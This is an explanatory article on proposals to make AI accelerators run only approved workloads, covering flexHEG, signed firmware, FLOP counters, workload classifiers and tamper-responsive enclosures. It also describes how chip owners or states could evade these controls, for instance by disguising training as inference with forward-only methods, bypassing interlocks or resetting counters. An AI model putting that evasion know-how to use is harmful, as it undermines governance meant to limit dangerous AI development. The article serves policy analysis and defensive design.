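# On-chip workload allowlisting: AI chips that run only approved workloads

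## What an on-chip allowlist is and what it must achieve

On-chip workload allowlisting is a proposal in AI governance to build or modify AI chips so that they run only the jobs an agreed authority has approved. These chips are accelerators, processors such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs that do the large matrix calculations of AI. A workload is a job that runs on one or more of them. Training workloads adjust a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Inference workloads run the model with its weights fixed, for instance to answer a user's question. No chip enforces such an allowlist for AI governance today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how ready hardware governance mechanisms are, puts the most similar mechanisms in its "requires R&D" tier.

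A rule might allow inference and block training runs above 10^26 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a total in FLOP measures the size of a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold, but the order only required developers to report systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If an NVIDIA H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, one chip would need roughly 8,000 years to reach the threshold. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), and that many chips would need about six months.

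Suppose a data center's operator wants to run a chatbot model that the authority has approved. A component next to the AI chip checks the code against the authority's signature, finds that it matches and lets the job run. Then the operator starts a large training run. The chips keep a shared count of the operations used to train the model, and the component blocks any step that would push the total past 10^26.

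An allowlist would block a weather simulation that nobody has submitted for approval, because it blocks everything not named on it, while a denylist would let the simulation run unless it was specifically listed. The example rule as worded combines elements of both, and it doesn't specify what happens to a training run of, say, 10^24 FLOP.

### Signed code, from phones to AI chips

Phones already work something like this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, whose chip has mechanisms that keep unauthorized apps off the device. The basic method is a cryptographic signature. The approving company signs software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the software, even by one character.

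Data-center chips make the same kind of check on their firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device and controls its basic functions. With secure boot, a chip loads only firmware that carries a valid signature, normally the manufacturer's. Rollback protection stops the owner from installing an older signed version with a known vulnerability. James Petrie found in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that public documentation suggests the H100 has both. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) also lists secure boot among the features NVIDIA has implemented.

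Secure boot checks the firmware but not the workload. Once an H100 has started up with NVIDIA's firmware, its owner can run any training code on it. An allowlist would extend the check to the workload.

Allowlisting AI workloads is harder than allowlisting phone apps. A phone app is a finished file that a reviewer can inspect before release. AI developers keep changing their code, and a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, each handling a small part of it. The chips' owner could also be a more capable attacker than a phone's owner. CNAS warns that companies don't usually design these commercial features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a data center's owner has.

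### Verification and enforcement

Some chips can also produce evidence of what they are running, through a process called attestation. The hardware uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement about the code and settings it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature remotely. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data and can attest to what it runs. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building on this to document how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's scheme, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a session key and a record of the software first loaded. The session key then signs any data and code that follow. An auditor with the full logs can use the signatures to check that the software ran as claimed.

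*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement means that the chip blocks a forbidden job before it runs.

Attestation alone can't enforce anything, because the owner still chooses the software. An owner who wants to train a forbidden model can load training code without checks, and the chip will run it at full speed. The owner will then have the model, though no valid certificate for the weeks of computing that produced it. Petrie and Aarne likewise say that a TEE makes workload records harder to falsify but does not prevent a developer from using other software.

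Inspectors may be able to detect workloads that were never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests a counter that can only go up and advances with every clock cycle the device runs without properly signed firmware. An inspector who reads a high number knows that something ran without being recorded. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that its verified workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centers, leaving no room for a secret run.

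*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that accompanied the first design, argues for enforcement because penalties after the fact may be worthless if a violation is so catastrophic that nobody can impose them. Petrie and colleagues add that deterrence fails against terrorists who don't care about punishment and against states powerful enough to resist it. They acknowledge that enforced rules are harder to build than verification, and that whoever sets the rules gains, with little effort, very far-reaching power over what everyone else does with their chips.

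An operating licence is a cruder form of enforcement that needs no insight into the workload. It is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops working. Unlike an allowlist, which approves jobs, it approves a chip or its owner. The expiry date is essential because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a "stop" signal. If the owner blocks a renewal, the chip stops when its licence expires. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two approaches by having the regulator renew a licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chips followed the rules.

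That combination can catch a violation too late. If licences last three months and the auditors catch every violation at renewal, the arithmetic above implies that 16,000 H100s would be only halfway to 10^26 FLOP when their licences ran out. A fleet of 50,000 would have finished in two months. A working allowlist would stop both runs.

The design closest to this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds two parts to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors what goes into and out of the AI chip and can enforce rules on it. The secure enclosure is a casing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor that either shows tampering or responds to it by wiping secret keys or disabling the chip. Without the enclosure, an owner with the right tools could cut the guarantee processor out of the circuit. FlexHEG is broader than allowlisting,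 since an owner could use one purely for verification, without blocking any workloads.

### Where the proposal came from

*Provably safe systems* (2023) includes an early version of the idea of on-chip allowlisting. Among safeguards that might stop an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, it lists data-center GPUs that would not run AI programs without a certificate of safety.

More practical work followed in January 2024, when CNAS and the research organization RAND each published a report on governance through chips. Export controls were the immediate motive. CNAS sketched a hardened security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware and, where applicable, its operating licence were up to date. In April, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argued that firmware alone might enable licensing on existing chips within a year, though physical attacks could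 still defeat it.

FlexHEG began as a concept of David Dalrymple ("davidad"). In his very ambitious version, several states would agree on a set of rules, and every chip would enforce them by itself, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report published in August 2024, gave the first full design. It lists Onni Aarne's affiliation as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Dalrymple's and Nora Ammann's as ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The same year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced a grant round for prototypes, estimated at $1 million to $4 million.

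In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in their own names, give a three-sentence entry to what they call an "allow list operation stack". An international authority would certify operations as narrow as inference with the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server, and would issue the specific GPU code for each. The chips would run only approved code, and a flexHEG could enforce this. The report lists this enforcement mechanism in a catalogue of verification methods, and it does help with verification, since a verifier who knows that a chip runs only approved code also knows what kind of code it has been running.

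ARIA then commissioned a three-part flexHEG report, dated April 2025. The four people who wrote the interim report also wrote Part I, the overview. Petrie and Aarne wrote Part II, on the engineering, and Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). These are the most detailed documents on the subject, but they are not an independent assessment, because the man who came up with the concept co-wrote Part I and had worked for ARIA.

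Part I is less ambitious than the earlier version. In it, Petrie and colleagues conclude that key aspects of Dalrymple's vision are likely infeasible, technically and politically, at least for early devices, partly because malicious intent leaves no technical trace on a chip. They now treat enforced rules as one possible configuration, with pure verification as a major alternative. This is a real retreat for allowlisting, since an allowlist depends on enforcement.

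On-chip allowlisting also remains a niche idea among people who design AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including Scher and Thiergart's. Seven include on-site inspectors, four would have an authority approve training runs in advance, and three include firmware-based licensing. The table has no separate row for chip-level allowlisting.

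### Who might attack it

How secure the hardware has to be depends on who is trying to break it. In an appendix to Part II, Petrie and Aarne consider four situations: domestic oversight, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and the protection of AI systems. Much depends on whether the adversary is covert, meaning they cheat only if they can hide it, or overt, meaning they no longer care about hiding it. Possible attacks include exploiting firmware bugs, resetting a FLOP counter by physical tampering, secretly wiring together clusters meant to be separate, and stealing the keys that authorize devices. An attacker might also leave the hardware alone and disguise a workload so that the rule misclassifies it.

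Petrie and Aarne accept imperfect security as long as most actors would lose more than they gain by breaking the rule. Inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers would supplement the hardware. This standard seems reasonable, but the precedent they cite does not support it. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret bioweapons program for years after signing it.

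Under domestic oversight, the adversary is a company acting covertly. Its staff might talk, so it can involve only a few trusted people. They might buy knowledge of a firmware flaw that would look accidental if discovered, or tamper with a handful of chips and report them lost. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Petrie and Aarne cite as one of the larger known deceptions of this type, involved dozens of employees. The hardware has to resist software attacks and make physical tampering hard to hide from a random inspection. Petrie and Aarne think even TEE-backed software, which has limited physical security, may be sufficient at this level when the goal is verification.

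In treaty verification, the adversary can be a state. It is still a covert adversary, because open cheating would leave nothing to verify, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the attack. It may also have helped to design or manufacture the devices. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a government that steers the design of the enclosure toward one that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. So outsiders must be able to audit the design and check that the finished chips match it. The enclosure can be merely tamper-evident, since the other side only needs to find out that tampering occurred.

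Treaty enforcement is the hardest case for the hardware, and the example rule would face it if states adopted the rule by treaty. A government that has decided to abandon the agreement doesn't mind leaving a broken seal, and might assign thousands of experts to the problem. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive and disable the chip before the attacker gets past the rule. The number of chips needed helps the defender somewhat. A state that wanted to reach 10^26 FLOP in six months would have to free around 16,000 H100s, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund considers it feasible to make physical attacks on each chip expensive and failure-prone enough to be unattractive at that scale. But a single exploit of a flaw in the guarantee software could work on the entire fleet. States also worry that a rival has hidden a backdoor in the mechanism to sabotage their chips, much as the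 Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. No state will install a mechanism that can block workloads unless it is convinced that the mechanism has no such backdoor.

When the aim is to protect an AI system from theft, the owner wants the hardware's protections to work. The attackers are outsiders or rogue employees who want the model's weights or architecture. They may need to compromise only one device, in which case the expense of breaking into thousands of chips does not protect the model.

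## Deciding which workloads are approved

The authority that runs an allowlist must decide how broad each approval should be. It could approve one piece of code for one type of server, or everything except a few forbidden operations. Narrower approvals make it easier for a chip to check whether a job breaks the rule, but they leave developers less freedom.

### Approving exact code or single jobs

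Scher and Thiergart's allowlist is the narrowest version, with certified code for tasks as specific as running Llama 70B. The authority has to see all of that code. Under the example rule, a data center could run its chatbot this way, but it couldn't train even a small model that needs far less than 10^26 FLOP unless the authority also issued training code.

Developers could no longer freely change their own software. If an engineer rewrote one routine to make a chatbot faster, the chip would block the new version even though it is harmless. Approved code could also allow violations if it were more flexible than the authority thought. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so code that multiplies any matrices in any order could be used to train a model. The authority would also have to specify the sequence of operations.

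Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this option as medium and expect it to take 2–5 years to design and implement. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems within a year. This quick estimate assumes political will on the scale of the US response to 9/11, an assumption they call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

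Alternatively, the authority could sign each workload separately. This suits the example rule better, because the authority could approve a training run of 10^24 FLOP and refuse one of 10^27. Scher and Thiergart give this approach the same rating, but warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A company that starts hundreds of small experiments a day would also need a signature for each, and another if it fixed a bug halfway through a run. The verifier could still miss a violation if a developer submitted one huge run as ten smaller ones that each looked acceptable.

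### Restricted frameworks and declared computations

Most developers write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which turns their code into instructions for the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest allowing access to the chip only through a restricted framework. This framework could leave out functions that forbidden workloads need, or require developers to enter a model's size before training it. The authority would inspect the framework and the values developers enter, but wouldn't have to read every program. For the example rule, the framework could leave inference unrestricted and provide a training function that stops at 10^26 FLOP.

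This can block harmless research, because a new method won't run if it needs a function the framework lacks. For the researcher, the effect is much the same as a false positive, although Petrie and Aarne argue that this approach avoids false positives because nobody can write a forbidden job in the first place. Missed violations would come from bugs. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk if the framework is adapted from a tool like PyTorch, which wasn't designed to be secure against its own users.

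A more flexible option is to have developers declare a compute graph, a record of every operation in the workload and the data it acts on. The guarantee processor checks that the chip does what the developer declared and that the graph complies with the rule. These checks can happen locally, so the authority needs to see only their result. To check a declaration, the processor can read the instructions sent to the chip or recompute a random sample of the chip's results. If an operator falsified 1% of the results and the processor checked 500 at random, it would have a more than 99% chance of finding a false one.

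With a static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph before the job starts. This is ideal for an allowlist because the chip can refuse the job before running any of it. The method works for a fixed number of inference steps on a simple model, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, because the path each piece of text takes through the network depends on its content and isn't determined until the data arrives.

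Rice's theorem also sets a theoretical limit. It implies that no general procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior, and training a model could be such a property. The theorem doesn't rule out checks on restricted kinds of programs, and Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much it matters for AI workloads. Their way around it is a dynamic declaration, in which the developer declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor logs it, so the processor doesn't have to predict which branch a program will take. This also solves the routing problem.

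The drawback is that the processor checks the job while it is running. This is fine for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because the processor can stop the run when it reaches the cap. A ban on some type of training would be harder to enforce, since the chip might do a fair amount of it before the processor recognized the pattern. A mistimed check could also miss a violation. Developers would have to give up some efficient ways of overlapping operations if the processor couldn't check them.

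The logs could become very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs 10 kernels (small programs that each carry out one step) per second and that describing each kernel takes 1 KB. At that rate, 100,000 chips working on one job would produce 1 GB of logs a second. A million chips would produce 10 GB a second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. The assumed rate seems low, because Llama 70B has 80 layers and a chip normally runs several kernels per layer for each token, or piece of a word, that it generates. The real logs could be hundreds of times larger, although they would be repetitive and should compress well. Petrie and Aarne conclude that for most rules, the devices would have to share the work of analyzing the graph.

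They nevertheless consider dynamic logging the most valuable of their options to develop. They estimate that the description language and the system that checks it would take about 20 person-years. Simple tests on the resulting graph, such as counting FLOP, might take another four person-years. Recognizing reinforcement learning workloads would take ten or more.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

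A FLOP count is easier to handle because each device can keep a short summary instead of the whole graph. Petrie and Aarne's method relies on an interlock, a component on the path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. It assumes that the interlock can already count its own chip's operations, and works as follows:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
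2. The interlock creates a new session ID for the chip and sets its count to zero.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session ID it knows of and the FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new IDs to its own log. If it already has an ID, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. Chip A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Keeping a separate count for every source makes the log longer, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take up only about 30 MB for a million sources.

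The obvious way to cheat is to take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back in as "data" so that its count starts over. To prevent this, the interlock records the size and hash of all outside data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor could then confirm where the data came from, perhaps by inspecting random samples. Data that isn't confirmed this way has to wait before the chips may use it. The interlock could admit small amounts without an explanation or a long delay, but it would track their total to keep it small.

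Petrie and Aarne give an example in which each run may use up to 10^26 FLOP and outside data can be used only after three months. They say that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs require only nine waits, so the minimum is 27 months plus the time spent computing. With 50,000 H100s, each run would take about two months, so the total would be roughly 46 months, compared with 19 without the waits. A patient developer could therefore still train a model past the 10^26 cap, but much more slowly.

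A more basic problem is that the counter includes inference, which the example rule does not limit. It adds up every operation that could have influenced the data on a chip, whatever the purpose. If 16,000 H100s served a chatbot while exchanging data, at the same utilization as in training, their count would pass 10^26 in about six months even though nobody had trained anything. The authority could exempt inference from the count, but the chip would then need a way to identify which operations are inference.

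### Automatic classification

A classifier might be able to infer this from signs such as power consumption, memory use and traffic between chips. Developers wouldn't have to change their code, and the authority might not need to see it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this on nine NVIDIA GPU models, using measurements that the chips already report once a second. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the workloads that weren't training.

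An inspector could tolerate that error rate and investigate the flagged cases, but it is far too high for a chip that automatically blocks whatever the classifier flags. If the errors were spread evenly over 16,000 chips serving a chatbot, about 490 would be blocked at any moment. Petrie and Aarne add that a developer may not want to reveal the real workload to clear up a false alarm, and suggest reproducing the error with a harmless workload.

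Disguised workloads are harder to detect, and Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult ones. Their results also depend on the measurements being genuine. In an ordinary data center, the operator's own software collects the measurements, so the operator could invent them or replay readings from a permitted job.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier with no examples of the disguise in its training data still detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the methods, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the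 fourth method raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, depending on the method and the model.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one chip and four ways of disguising a workload. The loss of speed might not deter a state either. At a 69% loss, a six-month run would take about 20 months. If the classifier is public, as an international agreement might require, an operator can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest rescanning old logs whenever the classifier improves, which might deter someone who fears being caught later but doesn't block the run.

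### Banning backpropagation

A chip could refuse to run backpropagation, the method developers normally use to train models, instead of recognizing training as a whole. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model produces an output. Backpropagation adds a backward pass, which works from the error back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

Scher and Thiergart rate a denylist of such operations as low feasibility, estimate that it would take 2–15 years, and say it may be impossible, because backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations. To isolate it, they would probably replace the AI software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them. The denylist would then be an allowlist of libraries, and the authority would need control over most of the software.

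The ban also fits the example rule poorly. It would stop every ordinary training run, however small. It could also cause false alarms outside AI, since weather forecasters fit their models to observations using adjoint methods, which rely on much the same mathematics as a backward pass. And it would miss any training that doesn't use a backward pass.

### Training that looks like inference

Evolution strategies are one way to train like this. The developer makes many copies of a model, makes small random changes to each copy's weights, and runs all the copies on the same tasks. The developer then moves the original model's weights toward the changes that scored best. Nearly all of the computing is inference.

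Until recently this worked only for small models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with just 30 copies of the model per round. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best result from standard reinforcement learning.

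*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version of evolution strategies that runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs in 12 hours, raising its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 13% to 30%. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) made the method more efficient. For the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the new version scored 7.9 percentage points higher on a set of school mathematics problems than one trained with EGGROLL.

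Other forward-only methods use much less memory than backpropagation, though they have tended to learn more slowly. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) trained models with up to 30 billion parameters (OPT-30B). Their method needs about 60 GB of memory for the largest model, compared with 600 GB for backpropagation.

Training a large model from scratch this way still takes far too much computing. When Sarkar and colleagues did it with a small language model, their largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, although it ended with a slightly better score. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains that the number of random trials per step and the computing per trial both grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a model ten times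 larger needs about 100 times as much computing per step. The paper's experiments used an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours, and its main comparison used models with only 8.44 million parameters.

So forward-only training is not a practical way around the example rule today. The 14-billion-parameter run used 384 GPU-hours, and reaching 10^26 FLOP at the H100's training speed would take more than 100,000 times as many. But forward-only training is a serious problem for a stricter rule that allows inference and no training. To enforce that rule, the authority would have to approve the exact weights along with the code, and the operator would need a new approval for every model update. Checking the main weights might not be enough, because EGGROLL leaves them in place and adds a small correction for each copy, so the approval would have to cover those corrections too.

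Reinforcement learning, already a standard part of training, blurs the line at a much larger scale. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation then adjusts the weights. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating samples as a bottleneck that ordinary pretraining doesn't have. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation took at least half of the training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it takes up to 70% of computing resources when answers can be 16,000 tokens long. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 80.8% of the time per step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 86.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

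These figures mostly measure time, and generation's share of FLOP is probably lower. Generating text is slow mainly because the chip has to keep fetching weights from memory. Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as a forward pass. So if a model generates each sample once and learns from it once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, or more if the developer discards some samples. A rule that counted only the weight updates would still miss a lot of the run.

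Reinforcement learning could also confuse a classifier that uses short recordings. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset included at least one complete weight update. But the 8-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* spent 373 seconds of a typical 462-second step generating text, so a random five-second recording would probably show only inference.

Petrie and Aarne's counter handles this better, because samples sent from one chip to another carry their FLOP history. It can still miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating a reasoning trace. If a separate inference cluster produces the samples and someone brings them over as a text file, they count as outside data. Text takes up so little space that the allowance for unexplained data would have to be small. At about four bytes per token, a million answers of 3,700 tokens, the average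 for the larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model, would fit into 15 GB. A three-month wait would still be very effective, because the model changes with every update and developers have to keep generating new samples. Samples that were three months old would be of little use.

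## Making the chip refuse everything else

Once the authority has decided what to approve, the chip has to check each job and refuse the rest. Petrie and Aarne don't set out the whole sequence for an allowlist, but their flexHEG components suggest the following:

1. When the power comes on, secure boot lets the guarantee processor load only firmware with valid signatures.
2. The guarantee processor checks that the chip's operating licence is still valid.
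3. The operator submits a job. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the code and looks for it on the authority's signed list.
4. If the hash is there, the interlock lets the code and data through to the AI chip. If not, the chip receives nothing.
5. While the job runs, the interlock counts FLOP and halts any training run that reaches 10^26.
6. Before the licence expires, the operator fetches a new one and may have to install an update first.

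An unlisted weather simulation would get no further than step 3. But the sequence works only if the chip runs the same code that the processor checked. An owner who can alter the code after the check, or send the chip instructions by another route, can submit an approved chatbot and train a model instead.

### Updates the owner can't avoid

The authority will sometimes need to update the firmware to fix a bug or change the rule. If the processor accepted any update, an owner could install one that left out the rule, so the processor has to check who signed each update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a k-of-n scheme, in which the processor stores the public keys of n parties and accepts an update only if at least k of those parties have signed it. The processor ignores signatures from unknown signers and counts each party only once.

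With five parties and a threshold of three, no two can loosen the cap or shut down everyone else's chips, but any three can block an update, including an urgent security fix. In general, with n parties and a threshold of k, any n − k + 1 can block an update, so a higher threshold protects better against abuse but makes repairs easier to obstruct. Petrie and Aarne would vary the threshold by type of update. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range, such as the FLOP cap.

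Old firmware versions still have valid signatures, so the processor also needs rollback protection. It stores a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower number.

The owner could also ignore updates. This is harmless if the aim is verification, since the attestation shows which version of the rules the chip is following. For enforcement, Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating licence specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would stop working until its owner installed the update. The owner can deliver licences and updates by any channel, so the method also works in data centers with no internet connection.

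With three-month licences, an owner who has just renewed can put off an update for three months, long enough for a large fleet to finish a forbidden run on firmware with a known security flaw. Shorter licences reduce the delay but burden operators, especially those who keep their chips offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, a one-way link, to bring licences in without letting data out. The chip also needs a reliable clock. If it counts its own clock cycles instead, an owner can leave chips idle and save up permitted running time.

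### Four places for the check

Petrie and Aarne consider four places where the check could run:

| Place | Protection | Main weakness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Attestation shows which software ran | The owner can load other software | Shortest |
| Firmware on existing chips | Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware | Physical attacks on secure boot; hard for outsiders to audit | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
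| Retrofitted part, such as a network card | A separate, auditable processor | The owner may detach or bypass it | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| The AI chip itself | Tampering means editing the chip | Needs the manufacturer's help; can't be added to existing chips | 3.7–7.9 years |

Software in a TEE can't enforce an allowlist by itself, but Petrie and Aarne expect checks developed there to carry over to dedicated hardware.

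Firmware could run the check on the AI chip without any new parts. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU, some of which can access everything on it. However, the manufacturer has to sign the firmware and keeps its chip designs secret, so a rival state would find it hard to confirm that the check does only what the manufacturer claims.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify. It carries the traffic between servers and already has programmable processors and encryption hardware. Data center operators can also replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in its version of the NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs.

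But a network card can monitor only part of a rack's activity. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection, which bypasses the card, and they get their instructions from CPUs in the same rack. The card could read the GPUs' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings. This gap is tolerable for the 10^26 cap, because 72 chips cut off from the network would need almost 40 years to reach it, even if each were three times as fast as an H100. It is a serious problem for a strict allowlist, because the same rack could run a small unapproved job in an afternoon.

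A check on the AI chip itself would close that gap, and an attacker would probably need specialized equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to tamper with it. But this option would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1–4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment. Either timeline would miss Petrie and Aarne's target by years, since they wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data center build-outs.

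### The interlock and the cost of encryption

An interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box. If the interlock is the only way into the chip, the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the chip to report what it is running. The interlock encrypts data that leaves the enclosure, because that data travels over cables the owner can reach.

Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips may send data to which others. Each guarantee processor creates a session key and gives it only to the declared recipients, after checking with an outside authority if the rules require this. Other chips can't read the data, so an owner can't secretly add 10,000 more chips to an approved job.

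Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power the encryption would take. They assume about 75 operations per byte and a chip that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. NVLink carries up to 900 GB a second, so the share is:

900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

Encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory, at 3,000 GB a second, would take about 11%. The estimate for PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network, is 0.5%. The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory speed, but the correct speed of 128 GB a second does give that result.

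These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits could lower them. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes significant at 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation requires the system, and 20% if there is high-level support for it. PCIe encryption would easily stay below the lowest of these thresholds, while NVLink encryption would probably need a legal requirement. Encryption is also only one source of overhead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

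### Keeping the owner out

The interlock is useless if the owner can remove it. A tamper-evident enclosure might need only seals and cameras, and Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing methods in 2–10 person-years. Stopping an owner who doesn't mind being caught requires a tamper-responsive enclosure.

This kind has sensors, for example a mesh of fine conductors in the walls whose resistance changes if someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged. To disable the chip after a breach, the enclosure could discharge capacitors into it or ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely. Wiping a key that unlocks the chip's firmware might not be enough, since one leaked copy of the firmware could make every wiped chip usable again.

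Heat makes all of this harder, because an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. An enclosure that also surrounds the cooler has to let air or liquid through its wall, and the openings may let an attacker in. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air channels with metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat through the wall.

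Repairs are a problem too, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected ones. An enclosure that holds many chips is quicker to design, but something inside it is more likely to fail. The operator could include spare chips, although this is harder in some network layouts, such as the grids Google uses for its TPUs.

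Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

They find it difficult to estimate the cost per device, which matters most for the example rule. A state with 100 teams that could each unlock one chip a day would have 16,000 unlocked H100s in a little over five months. If each chip took a month, the same teams would need about 13 years.

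### Spreading the lock through the chip

A flexHEG with one guarantee processor has a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or passing data along.

A block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new random number each time.

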